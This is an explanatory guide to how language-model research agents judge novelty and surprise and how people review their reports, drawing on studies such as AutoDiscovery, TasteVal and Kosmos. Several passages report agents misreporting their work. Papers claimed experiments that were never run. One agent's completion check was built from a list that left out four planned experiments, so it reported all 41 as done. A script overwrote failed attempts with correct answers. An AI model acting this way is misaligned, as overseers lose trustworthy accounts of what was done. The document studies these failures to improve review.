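Developers often have a language model make the final judgment on novelty, and that judgment can depend on how the prompt is worded. *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on ideas submitted to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. It made the task easy by using highly rated papers that reviewers had praised as original and low-rated papers that they had called unoriginal. It also included ideas that an older model had produced in a single attempt.

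In one test, GPT-5.4 picked the more novel of two ideas, one written by a human and one by an AI. One version of the prompt said that conference reviewers had found one idea novel and the other not. Removing that sentence cut the model's accuracy by 52.6 percentage points, to below 50%, and changed its verdict on 55.8% of the pairs. The accuracy figures assume that the human idea was always more novel, and a professor who compared 30 pairs without knowing their sources chose the human idea every time. The changed verdicts are a problem whatever the right answers are, because opposite verdicts on the same pair can't both be correct.

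Giving judges related papers helped little. One judge correctly called an idea novel because it combined two concepts, but dismissed it as a combination of existing ingredients after seeing separate papers on each concept. Another recognised a routine combination of known parts, but changed its mind when the papers it was given didn't contain that exact combination. Some judges did well at times. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, scored about 89 out of 100 on single ideas when the unoriginal ones were AI-written. But the same prompt change helped some judges and harmed others, so a developer can't assume that a prompt that works with one model will work with another.

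Finer distinctions are harder for models. *Think-Probe-Respond* (2026) tested models on Schopf and Färber's benchmark of 1,381 ideas, and the models mostly gave ratings of 3 or 4 on the five-level scale. The best model scored 17.1 out of 100 on a measure that weights each level equally, while random guessing would score about 18 or 19 given the benchmark's mix of ratings. The models' ratings were off by about one point on average, while always answering 3 would be off by 0.86.

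Schopf and Färber found that the models' written reasons closely resembled the experts' even when their scores differed. Models also seem to judge better when asked specific questions than general ones. In *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (2026), models rated AI-written research questions as highly novel and preferred them to questions from real papers, while experts preferred the real ones. When the models judged how narrowly each research question stuck to its source, their answers agreed much better with the experts' view of which ones were non-obvious. An agent should therefore use a model to find and describe overlap, and leave the score to a person.

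### Measuring surprise

An agent can measure surprise without searching the literature, by comparing what it expected with what it found. AutoDiscovery, a system from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), records a model's beliefs before and after each result and ranks its findings by the difference, a measure called Bayesian surprise.

If the model calls a hypothesis true k times out of n before it sees the results and m times out of n after, AutoDiscovery turns these counts into two beta distributions, curves that show how plausible each probability from 0 to 1 is:

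before: Beta(1 + k, 1 + n − k)

after: Beta(1 + k + m, 1 + 2n − k − m)

The averages of these curves are the model's beliefs, (1 + k)/(2 + n) before and (1 + k + m)/(2 + 2n) after. Bayesian surprise is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another:

surprise = ∫ after(θ) × ln[after(θ) / before(θ)] dθ

The original version counted this surprise only if the average belief crossed 0.5. Suppose that, before seeing any data, the model answers "true" 24 times out of 30 to the hypothesis that larger lakes contain more fish species. The table shows three possible outcomes.

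| "True" answers after the results | Belief before | Belief after | Divergence | Surprise counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 30 | 0.78 | 0.45 | 7.6 | 7.6 |
| 8 of 30 | 0.78 | 0.53 | 4.5 | 0 |
| 30 of 30 | 0.78 | 0.89 | 1.5 | 0 |

With eight "true" answers, the belief falls by 0.25, but the surprise still counts as zero. In February 2026, Agarwal and colleagues began rewarding the size of the change in average belief instead. They also replaced the true-or-false answers with five options, from "definitely false" to "definitely true".

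The divergence also depends on choices unrelated to the evidence. If AutoDiscovery asked 300 times instead of 30 and got the same proportions, the 7.6 would become more than ten times as large. The formula also gives equal weight to the answers from before and after the results, which is arbitrary, though the new version lets researchers set the weight. Agarwal and colleagues defend using a formula with an example. GPT-4o's belief that health predicts lifespan was 0.96, but it dropped to 0.51 after the model read 25 facts for and 25 against, as if the model had no prior knowledge. The formula gives 0.74. Strictly, evidence that favours neither side should leave the belief at 0.96, so 0.74 is also a compromise. Newer models may not need the formula, since *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) concludes that current models with suitable tools could already make complex belief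 updates.

### What a search for surprise finds

AutoDiscovery also uses surprise to decide what to test next. It arranges hypotheses in a tree, where each new one builds on the results along its branch. It returns most often to branches that have produced surprises, but also tries neglected ones. Agarwal and colleagues ran it on 21 datasets from fields including biology and economics, with 500 hypotheses per dataset. It found 5% to 29% more surprises than other search methods. When they replaced GPT-4o with the reasoning model o4-mini, a simpler search that always followed the most surprising branch did just as well.

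They also compared Bayesian surprise with three simpler rewards, based on the model's direct assessment of whether a hypothesis was surprising, interesting or useful. People with a master's degree or doctorate in a technical field rated the hypotheses from each search, scoring interest and usefulness from 0 to 1.

| What the search rewarded | Surprising to people | Interest | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
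| Bayesian surprise | 67% | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| Model says "surprising" | 11% | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Model says "interesting" | 15% | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Model says "useful" | 21% | 0.73 | 0.78 |

Measuring a change in belief was far better at finding results that surprised people than asking the model directly, but those results were no more interesting or useful than the others. The simplest explanation is that surprise and value are different, so searching for surprising results doesn't find more valuable ones. Agarwal and colleagues instead take this as a sign that interest and usefulness are too subjective to measure well, which is plausible because the raters typically spent about a minute on each hypothesis.

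Ranking findings by surprise can also repeat the errors of significance testing. AutoDiscovery's instructions give "significant predictor" as an example of a relationship a hypothesis can state. If the p-value for such a hypothesis is 0.06, a model may conclude that the hypothesis is false, and a result that only reflects a small sample then looks like a surprising discovery. In most of the surprises in the original study, the model expected the data to support a hypothesis and they did not. The instructions also encourage subgroup analyses, which make chance surprises more likely. An agent that tests 500 hypotheses per dataset and ranks its findings by surprise still needs the same safeguards as one that uses p-values.

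In *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery*, AutoDiscovery updates the model's beliefs during the run instead of keeping them fixed. This and changes to the search raised total surprise, measured against the updated beliefs, by about 31% on average across five fields.

### A classroom trial

Students at the University of Washington tried AutoDiscovery on their own research questions in spring 2026. Ai2's *Teaching future scientists to interrogate AI tools for scientific discovery* reports that 25 teams proposed projects and ten projects went ahead, each lasting several weeks.

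A group of students gave AutoDiscovery 24,000 simulated configurations of a nuclear reactor. About half of the hypotheses it produced were illogical, and the students considered none worth pursuing. When given real measurements from reactor experiments, it produced about 15 leads that might be worth pursuing. The students still had to check whether each lead was physically plausible and do a literature search on the strongest ones.

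According to the group, AutoDiscovery rates surprise against real-world knowledge, so its ratings were less reliable on artificial data. This makes sense, because a simulation can contain patterns that reflect only how someone set it up. But it can't be the whole explanation, because another group used data from six million polymer simulations and found an apparent exception to a decades-old rule about how two estimates of an atom's charge differ. The two reactor datasets may also have differed in size, labelling or subject, and one group's experience isn't enough to separate these possible causes.

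Other projects show why surprise, novelty and consequences need separate judgments:

- The polymer result was surprising and apparently new, since the students found no published explanation for it. Its consequences are unknown.
- A group working on light-sensitive proteins found that successful designs held the light-sensitive part at a few strong points instead of many weak ones. This matched a long-established principle, so it was hardly new or surprising, but it could save the group time in the laboratory.
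- A group studying lithium-ion batteries found signs that the routine tests used to check a battery's health may speed up its ageing. This was surprising and would matter if true, because the tests would be distorting what they measure. It is only a correlation, and confirming it would take a controlled experiment.

Ai2 developed AutoDiscovery and chose which projects to describe, so the examples may be better than average. The leads are also only candidates. Ai2 itself warns that a surprising result is not necessarily important.

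To argue that a finding is important, the agent should name who would act differently if it were true, what they would do, and how large the effect would have to be. In the battery example, researchers would test less often or correct their estimates of battery life, provided the tests caused a meaningful share of the wear. A specialist can dispute each part of that argument, whereas a surprise score of 7.6 gives them no reasoning to dispute. If the agent can't name anyone who would act or think differently, it should leave the finding out of its headline findings, however surprising it is.

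### Can developers train scientific judgement?

Mitchener and colleagues expect that training could bring Kosmos's "scientific taste" closer to that of expert scientists and so increase the number of valuable findings per run, but they don't test this. Training needs many examples of good and bad judgement, and importance is hard to label.

*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) trains one model to predict, from titles and abstracts alone, which of two papers has more citations for its field and age. It then uses that model's scores as the reward for training a second model to propose ideas. Citations are plentiful and reflect the judgement of many scientists over years. But they also depend on fashion and on how famous the authors are, and a result that saves a laboratory from a useless experiment may receive few citations. A model trained this way could learn to propose popular topics,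 mistaking citations for scientific value much as research agents mistake statistical significance for it.

The best evidence that AI systems can exercise some scientific judgement comes from AI research itself. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, gave models eight unpublished tasks, such as choosing training data for a language model. The model being tested designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent ran them. Each attempt had up to 40 hours of computing time on one processor. At least two human experts attempted each task under the same conditions, and the best human attempt was the standard. The main measure was

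compute multiplier = computing time the expert needed / computing time the model needed

to reach the same score. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it needed less than half the experts' computing time. An attempt cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The leading models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, although the quality of their final results has improved much more slowly. Jaffe and Sherburn note that developers may not yet be training directly for this skill, so the improvement may be a by-product of more capable models.

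Models were still worse than experts at deciding whether a result meant anything. The strongest experts first repeated the same experiment to measure how much the score varied, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. This mistake concerns chance rather than importance, but it shows that a model can choose experiments efficiently and still interpret the results poorly.

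None of the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component that was absent from the literature, and neither did any of the experts' submissions. This may be because the tasks reward good combinations of known methods. However, Jaffe and Sherburn used a language model to classify the submissions, and such models are unreliable judges of novelty.

### Fields without quick results

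Unlike most scientific problems, each TasteVal task has a clear target, and scoring an attempt usually takes less than ten minutes. A study of ageing in mice can take years, and learning whether its findings mattered may take even longer. An agent in such a field gets less feedback during its work, and its developers have fewer outcomes to train it on. TasteVal also sets the problem in advance, so it doesn't test whether a model can choose one worth solving.

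Jaffe and Sherburn tested part of this difference by hiding the scoring method on four tasks. The multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54 for Claude Opus 5.0 and from 0.14 to 0.057 for the older Opus 4.5. Four tasks are too few to measure the drop precisely, and the 95% intervals are consistent with no drop. The experts had the scoring method, so the results also don't show how models and people would compare if neither had it. Both models usually built their own tests. Opus 5.0 often used public data chosen to resemble the hidden data, while Opus 4.5 mostly reused its training data, which often predicted the real score poorly.

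The skill probably carries over best to problems with an agreed target that a laboratory can measure within days, such as making a solar cell more efficient. There is much less reason to expect it to help with Kosmos's problem of choosing which of many findings deserves a biologist's time, because that choice has no score to improve.

Developers could create some of the missing feedback by recording whether an agent's findings replicated, whether anyone built on them, and whether they changed a decision. Laboratories would also have to follow up a random sample of the findings that the agent ranked low. Otherwise, nobody would learn which valuable findings it had ranked too low.

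## Reviewing a finished report

A reviewer has to decide which of an agent's findings to believe and which to pursue. A Kosmos report contains three or four narratives of about 25 claims each. At 20 minutes per claim, checking everything would take 25 to 33 hours, mostly on statements that affect no decision. Mitchener and colleagues add that each narrative is based on eight or nine agent tasks, so a whole report uses at most about 36 of the 202 tasks in an average run. A reviewer who reads only the report therefore sees less than a fifth of what the agent tried.

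### Where to start

1. **Find the conclusion that would prompt action.** Write it in one sentence.
2. **Find the interpretation statements it rests on.** Cross them out one at a time. If the conclusion survives without a statement, leave that statement for later. About 19 of the 102 statements in the Kosmos evaluation were interpretations, which suggests roughly five per narrative.
3. **Trace each one to its analysis.** Open the code and its output, and confirm that the number comes from the right group, measurement and run.
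4. **Apply the checks, cheapest first.** Stop when a claim fails badly enough to settle the decision.

*Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (2026) proposes a similar approach for journals. Authors would name one primary claim and attach a plan for verifying it, and an AI assistant would link each main claim to its evidence.

Tracing a number means checking that it is the result the report says it is, not just that it appears in the agent's files. In *Beyond fabrication*, human annotators checked 256 numerical claims from 18 AI-written papers. About four in five of the unsupported numbers existed in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, measurement or run. Searching the files for the value would have accepted 87% to 95% of these misattributed numbers. Kosmos made a similar mistake in the mouse-cooling study. It reported a very strong negative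 correlation between a lipid measure and the molecule carnosine, but the expert who repeated the analysis found only a weak one (p ≈ 0.3) and concluded that Kosmos had mixed up the values of some mice.

A claim that a reviewer can't trace may still be true. *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (2026) audited claims from several systems on a fixed budget. It could not verify 7.2% of the records from XCIENTIST, or 41.8% to 58.6% of those from the comparison systems. A wider search then supported 22 of XCIENTIST's 26 unverified records. Reviewers should check untraceable claims further before acting on them.

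The reviewer should open the paper cited for each statement about the literature and check that the direction of the effect, the people studied and the outcome match. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (2026) found that agents frequently write oversimplified conclusions that their cited sources don't support. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026) compared AI-written conclusions with published systematic reviews. Depending on the system, 44.8% to 84.0% of the conclusions contained at least one fact that contradicted the review, and models often reported a treatment's effect in the wrong direction.

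"Cheapest first" should also take into account how often a check settles the matter. If a check takes c minutes and has a probability q of ending the review, the best order starts with the lowest c/q. Here is an example with invented figures:

| Check | Minutes (c) | Chance of ending the review (q) | c/q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of effect and unit of replication | 5 | 20% | 25 |
| Closest earlier paper | 60 | 40% | 150 |
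| Analysis of the best rival explanation | 180 | 50% | 360 |

Checking a claim in this order takes 139 minutes on average, compared with 212 in the reverse order. The calculation assumes that the checks fail independently. A laboratory can replace these figures with its own after reviewing a few reports.

### A record for each claim

The reviewer needs the same few facts about every important claim. The agent can draft a record of them, and someone else should check it against the files. This one is for the claim about membrane lipids that an expert refuted in the Kosmos evaluation:

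| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Size, with interval | 1.0 percentage point higher in cooled mice than in warm ones (0.1 to 2.0) |
| Unit of replication | The mouse: six cooled, five warm |
| Number of tests | Blank until someone counts them in the log |
| Best rival explanation | Warm housing lowered the share, since untreated mice fell in between |
| Closest earlier paper | Blank until someone searches, perhaps starting with hibernating animals |
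| Consequence | If the shift is large enough to protect membranes, biologists could test ways to increase it |

The blanks are useful because reviewers tend to overlook missing information, and an empty field for the number of tests is hard to miss. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave them to several AI reviewers. The best one caught 71 errors, and together they caught 93. The seven that every system missed were all deletions, including one paper's preregistration details and its statement that all measures had been reported.

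### Wording that follows the evidence

Each step up in wording needs more evidence:

| Wording | What the evidence has to include |
|---|---|
| "differed in this sample" | Correct measurements and arithmetic |
| "is associated with" | An interval that leaves little doubt about the direction, after allowing for the number of tests |
| "predicts" | Accurate predictions for people or samples the agent had not used |
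| "causes" | Random assignment, or analyses that rule out the main rival explanations |
| "causes, by means of" | An experiment that changes the proposed mechanism and sees the outcome change |

A report can say "has no effect that matters" only when the verdict is "too small to matter". For an undecided result, it should say that the study was inconclusive. Agents often get this wrong. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a twelve-week experiment by Rehaan Ahmad, Samuel Schmidgall and colleagues in which AI agents wrote 936 studies and reviewed one another's work. Of 552 abstracts that reported null results, 68% presented a non-significant result as proof that there was no effect.

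Cautious adjectives don't make up for a verb that is too strong. Kosmos called the lipid shift "modest", but still wrote that it "implicates compositional remodeling" as a way of adapting to cold that could help preserve membranes and supply protective molecules. A version that follows the evidence would be:

> Lipids containing polyunsaturated fatty acids averaged 31.0% of this class in six cooled mice, 30.0% in five warm mice and 30.6% in six untreated mice. The difference between the cooled and warm mice was 1.0 percentage point (95% interval 0.1 to 2.0). The study did not measure membrane function, and a shift of this size may not affect it.

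The rewrite keeps the measurement but drops the proposed mechanism. It also includes the untreated mice, because the data don't show that cooling raised the share above normal (the interval for that difference is about −0.3 to 1.1 points). If the experimenters chose at random which mice to keep warm, "temperature changed the share" would be a fair causal claim, but it still wouldn't be evidence that the brain was protected.

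Claims can also be too broad. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) narrows the claim that the AI Scientist autonomously performs scientific discovery to the claim that it automates much of the work of producing machine-learning papers and can reach workshop standard under restricted conditions. The narrower claim is still strong, and it includes the setting in which the result was observed.

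### Four findings, ranked twice

Suppose an agent looks for things that lower blood pressure and reports four findings. All the figures in this example are invented. Before the run, a doctor set the smallest effect of interest at 3 mmHg (millimetres of mercury, the usual unit of blood pressure). Individual readings have a standard deviation of 16 mmHg.

| Finding | People per group | Reduction, mmHg (95% interval) | p-value | Rank by p-value | Rank after review |
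|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who take a certain vitamin have lower blood pressure | 100 | 16 (12 to 20) | 3 × 10⁻¹¹ | 1 | 3 |
| Tea drinkers have lower blood pressure | 50,000 | 0.5 (0.3 to 0.7) | 8 × 10⁻⁷ | 2 | 4 |
| A low-salt diet lowers blood pressure | 300 | 6 (3.4 to 8.6) | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 3 | 2 |
| A new breathing exercise lowers blood pressure in a randomised trial | 20 | 9 (−1 to 19) | 0.08 | 4 | 1 |

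The tea finding fails the first check, which takes a minute, because its whole interval is far below 3 mmHg. Nobody then needs to search the literature or consider rival explanations.

The salt finding is large and solid, but doctors have known about it for decades. It belongs in the report as one line because it shows that the data can detect a real effect.

The vitamin finding passes the size check easily, but a reduction of 16 mmHg is suspicious because it is more than a single blood-pressure drug usually achieves. The reviewer looks for a batch difference and finds that 90 of the 100 vitamin users went to a clinic whose monitor read about 19 mmHg too low, compared with 10 of the 100 non-users. Within each clinic, the average difference is 1 mmHg, with an interval from −6 to 8. The vitamin might still have a small effect, but this dataset gives no particular reason to expect one.

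The remaining finding, on the breathing exercise, is the only one of the four that gives the doctor something new to do. An agent that dropped results with p-values above 0.05 would not have reported it. The finding is far from established, and the estimated reduction of 9 mmHg is probably too high because the agent picked it out of a small study. But the exercise would be cheap, and a reduction of even 5 mmHg would matter to patients. A trial with about 160 people per group would have 80% power to detect a reduction of that size.

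### What AI reviewers can check

Agents can take over much of the tracing if they run the code. In the experiment Maier describes, agents founded a journal. When its panel of referees stopped for lack of credit, the agent serving as editor read the code behind three submissions and found a mismatch between code and claim in each within 15 minutes. In one submission, a script had overwritten failed attempts with the correct answer.

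Referees that saw only the text did much worse. They caught the flaw in 11 of 16 faulty drafts but raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, so their objections barely distinguished the two. Their criticisms were still useful as leads. A guest editor turned 276 of them into scripts and ran them on the data. The headline conclusion failed in 77 of 156 cases where the referee had called the problem major, and in 24 of 120 where the referee had called it minor.

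*Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (2026) also cites evaluations in which checking the code, data and execution records exposed failures that reading the text alone did not. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) tested a reviewer that looks up cited papers and runs code to check numbers. It caught citation errors better than other reviewers did, but not in machine-learning papers, possibly because the models already knew that literature well. Looking up cited papers may therefore help most in fields that a model knows less about.

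The agents in the 936-study experiment produced fewer new ideas than people did. In continual learning, which means teaching a model new tasks without making it forget old ones, 20% of 125 agent studies introduced a new method, phenomenon, benchmark, metric or problem, compared with 90% of 166 human papers. This comparison favors the humans, because their papers had all been accepted at major conferences, while the agents' studies had not been selected this way. Against ordinary human preprints, the agents scored only 0.39 points lower for novelty on a ten-point scale. But the judges were language models reading text, and such judges did badly elsewhere in the same experiment.

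Human experts don't always review papers better than AI does. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, had 45 scientists rate 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from Nature journals. The scientists judged 60.0% of the criticisms from a reviewer based on GPT-5.2 to be correct, significant and well supported, compared with 48.2% from the best human reviewer of each paper. The AI reviewers could make at most five criticisms per paper, while people averaged nearly nine, which may have raised the AI's percentage. The AI reviewers also exaggerated minor problems and didn't always know a subfield's normal methods, and both faults make it harder to judge what matters.

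AI reviewers also tend to make the same criticisms as one another. In the same study, 21% of criticisms overlapped between pairs of AI reviewers, compared with 3% between pairs of people. Combining different systems still helped in Litvak's test, but a claim may pass several AI reviews only because they all miss the same problem. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (2026) recommends sending people the claims on which automated tools disagree or reach no conclusion, but warns that this won't flag a claim that every tool misreads in the same way. The human reviewer should therefore also check a few randomly chosen claims that passed every automated check.

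If a run produces more candidates than experts can read, an automatic filter can remove some of the bad ones. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) built a filter that limits how many valid solutions it wrongly rejects. With it, people had to review 46% fewer invalid solutions than when models voted. They tested the filter on problems whose solutions are either valid or invalid, but a finding's importance is less clear-cut. *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026) reports that automated evaluators agreed only weakly with scientists about the merit of research ideas, though the scientists were biased towards ideas that resembled their own. A filter can safely discard claims with broken code or the wrong sample size, but a person should decide which of the rest matter.

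### Why the agent shouldn't review its own report

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can carry out research that scientists want done. Scientists, most of them from US national laboratories, proposed 15 unpublished follow-ups to their own papers and listed the conditions a good follow-up would have to meet. Nine agents attempted each follow-up. None of the 135 resulting papers met every condition, and 114 failed the integrity check.

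| Problem | Papers affected, out of 135 |
|---|---|
| Paper and code did not match | 90 |
| Numbers contradicted the recorded evidence | 85 |
| Paper claimed work that the agent had not done | 68 |
| Comparisons or conclusions were misleading | 21 |

A single fault was enough to fail a paper on the integrity check. If papers had needed to meet only 90% of the conditions, 31 would have passed instead of 21. The result also depends on the judge, which was GPT-6 Astra, the model behind the best-performing agent. *Beyond fabrication* had another company's model regrade 30 of the papers, and it ranked the agents' developers in the same order but passed twice as many papers. Integrity defects are clearly common, but 114 is not a precise count. The best agents also did much better than the rest, with 11 of GPT-6 Astra's 15 papers passing.

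A reviewer should compare the report with the plan written before the run, because the agent's own checklist can contain the same omission as its work. Lee and colleagues read the records of 64 runs in which agents had several chances to review and improve their work, and found that the agent had checked it too leniently in 58 of them. In one run, Claude Fable 5 left four planned experiments out of the program that launched the experiments. It then built its completion check from that program's list, so the check reported that all 41 experiments were finished.

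### Hiding the p-value until the reviewer has judged the size

A person who reviews the report can make the same mistake as the agent, since many researchers also change their reading of identical averages when the p-value crosses 0.05. The claim record can reduce this risk by revealing its contents in stages:

1. Show the estimate in its original units, and ask what would follow if it were exactly right.
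2. Show the interval, and ask whether the answer changes at either end.
3. Show the p-value and the number of tests, and ask how likely the effect is to be real.

The reviewer must not see the interval before the second stage, because it reveals whether the result is significant. The reviewer should write down each answer before seeing the next item and explain any later change.

The experiments by McShane and colleagues support this only indirectly, because they varied the p-value but did not test showing it later. Software can make an AI reviewer follow the same order, which may work better than the warnings that made some models worse.

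A laboratory can test the method on its own reports by showing reviewers the p-value first on a random half of the records and last on the other half. It can then compare how often reviewers call an effect important in each half when the effect is below the threshold set before the run.

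## Testing an agent for the error

A reviewer catches an agent's mistakes one report at a time. To find out how often an agent confuses significance with importance, a laboratory has to run it many times on data with a known answer. Four tests cover the main faults:

| Test | What changes between runs | What a sound agent does | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | The p-value, from 0.049 to 0.051 | Gives almost the same reading | Gap between the two sets of answers |
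| Trivial effect | The sample size, with the effect fixed at 0.02 standard deviations | Calls the effect unimportant every time | Share of runs that list it as a main finding |
| Shuffled data | Whether the data are real or shuffled | Reports nothing in the shuffled data | Share of shuffled runs that report a finding |
| Rewording | Harmless details of the request | Reaches the same conclusion | Share of pairs of runs that disagree |

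Only the trivial-effect test measures the confusion itself. The others measure dichotomous reading, false positives and instability.

### Moving the p-value across 0.05

The threshold test is based on multiple-choice questions from McShane and colleagues. For an agent, it is better to ask for a written conclusion on each of two versions of a dataset that differ by a few people, so that one gives a p-value of 0.049 and the other 0.051.

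Someone who can't see the p-values decides whether each conclusion favours the treatment. The evidence is slightly weaker at 0.051 than at 0.049, so the laboratory should also measure a step of the same size elsewhere, such as 0.047 to 0.049. If the share of conclusions favouring the treatment changes much more across 0.05 than across the other step, that is a sign that the agent is treating 0.05 as a cutoff. With 100 runs at each p-value, the test has 80% power to detect a change of about 20 percentage points in that share.

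### Planting a trivial effect

1. Take a dataset with at least 100,000 people and choose an outcome, such as blood pressure.
2. Shuffle the outcome among the people, which breaks its links with everything else.
3. Divide the people into two groups and adjust the values until the group averages differ by exactly 0.02 standard deviations.
4. Make smaller versions with the same difference.
5. Ask the agent to report the findings that matter most.

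| People per group | Difference, in standard deviations | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.65 |
| 10,000 | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| 50,000 | 0.02 | 0.0016 |

An agent that judges importance by effect size will leave the effect out of its main findings in all three versions, while one that judges by significance will include it only in the largest version.

The dataset also needs a large planted effect on another outcome, perhaps 0.5 standard deviations. Otherwise an agent that dismissed everything as trivial would get full marks. Stating the smallest effect of interest in half of the runs helps show whether the agent lacks that figure or fails to use it.

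### Shuffling the data

Shuffling each column separately breaks all the relationships in a dataset without changing the individual values. Nusrat and Nusrat used random gene sets to test a single claim, but a shuffled dataset can be used to test the agent itself.

The agent has to treat the control data as it would real data. *Phantom Evidence* (2026), a paper on how generative AI produces false positives, recommends putting controls through the whole procedure, including the rules for selecting results and splitting the data. An agent that explores freely will nearly always find a p-value below 0.05 somewhere, so the score should depend on whether the agent reports that result as a finding.

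When data include many measurements per subject, the laboratory needs to shuffle whole subjects between the groups. If it shuffles individual cells instead, cells from the same mouse no longer resemble one another, and an agent that mistakenly counts cells as subjects will look reliable. Moving whole mice preserves the resemblance, so the mistake produces false positives.

### Rewording the request

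Changing the phrasing, reordering the columns and adding a column of irrelevant data are harmless changes, but telling the agent what to look for is not. Balani and Panda (2026), in *Reporting Under Pressure*, gave a language model fixed summaries of four results, each with four different requests, and collected 30 reports for every combination. With a neutral request or a request for honesty, the model drew the wrong conclusion in at most 13% of reports on any result.

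When told to be brutally critical, the model wrongly cast doubt on a real effect in 29 of 30 reports. When told to search for signs of significance, in all 30 reports it mistook a small, inconclusive study for good evidence of no effect, even though the request encouraged the opposite conclusion.

Balani and Panda scored facts and tone separately, which is worth copying. The search for significance changed the tone of 90% of the reports on a large study that found no effect, but it changed none of their conclusions. A laboratory that measured only the reports' enthusiasm would have thought the conclusions were changing too. Balani and Panda used one summary for each kind of result and a language model as the judge, so their percentages may not apply to other data.

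### The sanity checks

*Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues, 2026) combined shuffled data with rewording. It tested GPT-5.2-Codex, an OpenAI coding model, on eleven datasets from BLADE, a benchmark that pairs data from published studies with research questions. The agent answered each question with a score from 0 (a strong no) to 100 (a strong yes).

For each dataset, the team ran the agent 100 times on the real data and 100 times on shuffled data. They divided the runs equally among five changes:

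- irrelevant extra columns
- generic column names
- column names swapped at random
- a statement that the answer is yes
- a statement that the answer is no

Swapping column names isn't harmless, since an analyst who trusts the labels will test the wrong variable. But the type of change accounted for less than 6% of the variation in scores in every real dataset, when chance alone would give about 4%. Most of the disagreement therefore came from running the agent again.

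The **Yes check** tests whether the average score on real data is above 50. The team drew 100 scores at random from the 100 real ones, allowing repeats, took their average, and did this 10,000 times. The agent passes if fewer than 5% of the averages are 50 or lower.

The **Overlap check** compares the scores on real and shuffled data:

overlap = ∫ min(f_real(x), f_shuffled(x)) dx

Here f_real and f_shuffled are smoothed curves showing how often the agent gives each score for real and shuffled data. The overlap is 0 if the curves are completely separate and 1 if they are identical. The agent passes if the overlap is below 0.2. Someone guessing from a single score whether the data were real or shuffled could be right at most 1 − overlap/2 of the time, which is 90% when the overlap is 0.2.

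| Question | Average, shuffled | Average, real | Overlap | Checks passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do better-looking teachers get higher ratings? | 7.2 | 69.9 | 0.000 | Both |
| Do humans lose more teeth than other primates? | 26.5 | 93.9 | 0.019 | Both |
| Do dark-skinned footballers get more red cards? | 23.2 | 64.3 | 0.052 | Both |
| Do age, sex and help affect how well chimpanzees crack nuts? | 30.4 | 70.0 | 0.069 | Both |
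| Does gender affect mortgage approval? | 29.8 | 53.5 | 0.102 | Both |
| Do schools with fewer students per teacher do better? | 17.3 | 55.8 | 0.280 | Yes check |
| Do group size and location affect which monkeys win a contest? | 24.5 | 29.9 | 0.540 | Neither |
| Do people prepare less for hurricanes with feminine names? | 21.1 | 27.6 | 0.549 | Neither |
| Does a simplified web page help people with dyslexia read faster? | 24.6 | 21.4 | 0.681 | Neither |
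| Do children make extramarital affairs less likely? | 30.5 | 20.5 | 0.746 | Neither |
| Does children's copying of others vary with age and culture? | 31.9 | 34.5 | 0.842 | Neither |

In six of the eleven datasets, a "yes" was not well supported, but a single run of the agent could have produced one. In five of those six, however, the agent's average answer was "no", which may well be correct.

The schools dataset is the exception. The agent leaned towards "yes" there, but its scores varied so much that some were similar to its scores on shuffled data. Its average was still 38.5 points higher on the real data than on the shuffled data, so the result shows inconsistency more than an inability to tell signal from noise. The agent would have passed with a cut-off of 0.3.

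Like other significance tests, the Yes check gets easier to pass with more runs, because it only tests whether the average is above 50, however slightly. With 1,000 runs and the spread seen in the mortgage dataset, an average of 51 would usually be enough. A laboratory should decide beforehand what average counts as a real "yes", perhaps 60, and check whether the whole confidence interval lies above it.

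### Effects that explain 1% of the variance

Rewolinski and colleagues also replaced the outcomes with simulated ones, in which the explanatory variables accounted for only 1% of the variance. On two datasets, red cards and mortgages, the agent's average answer was still "yes". This is the most direct measurement so far of an agent treating a significant effect as one that matters. Both datasets had passed the original checks, which used shuffled data for comparison, but failed when these weak effects were used instead.

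Two details make the result less damning. First, the agent was instructed to answer "yes" to relationships that were consistently significant and to score them by strength, so a score of 55 for a weak effect would have followed the instructions. Second, it was asked whether a relationship existed, not whether it was large enough to act on, and in the simulated data one did exist.

The effects were also not tiny. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineers, lists 1% of variance as the conventional "small" effect. With two groups of equal size, that is a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, which becomes significant with about 400 people in total. A difference of 0.02 standard deviations explains only 0.01% of the variance. It would be a much stronger test to repeat the experiment with an effect that small, remove the instruction about significance,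 and ask the agent what someone should do.

### Why the agent said yes to shuffled data

The agent sometimes answered "yes" when the data contained no relationships at all. Rewolinski and colleagues traced most of these answers to two failures.

One error was misreading p-values. In a shuffled version of the affairs data, 24.7% of people with children had had an affair, compared with 25.7% of people without. The p-value was 0.78, and 0.87 after adjusting for other factors. The agent concluded that the data provided evidence that children make affairs less likely, and gave a score of 80. It had apparently taken the high p-value as strong evidence.

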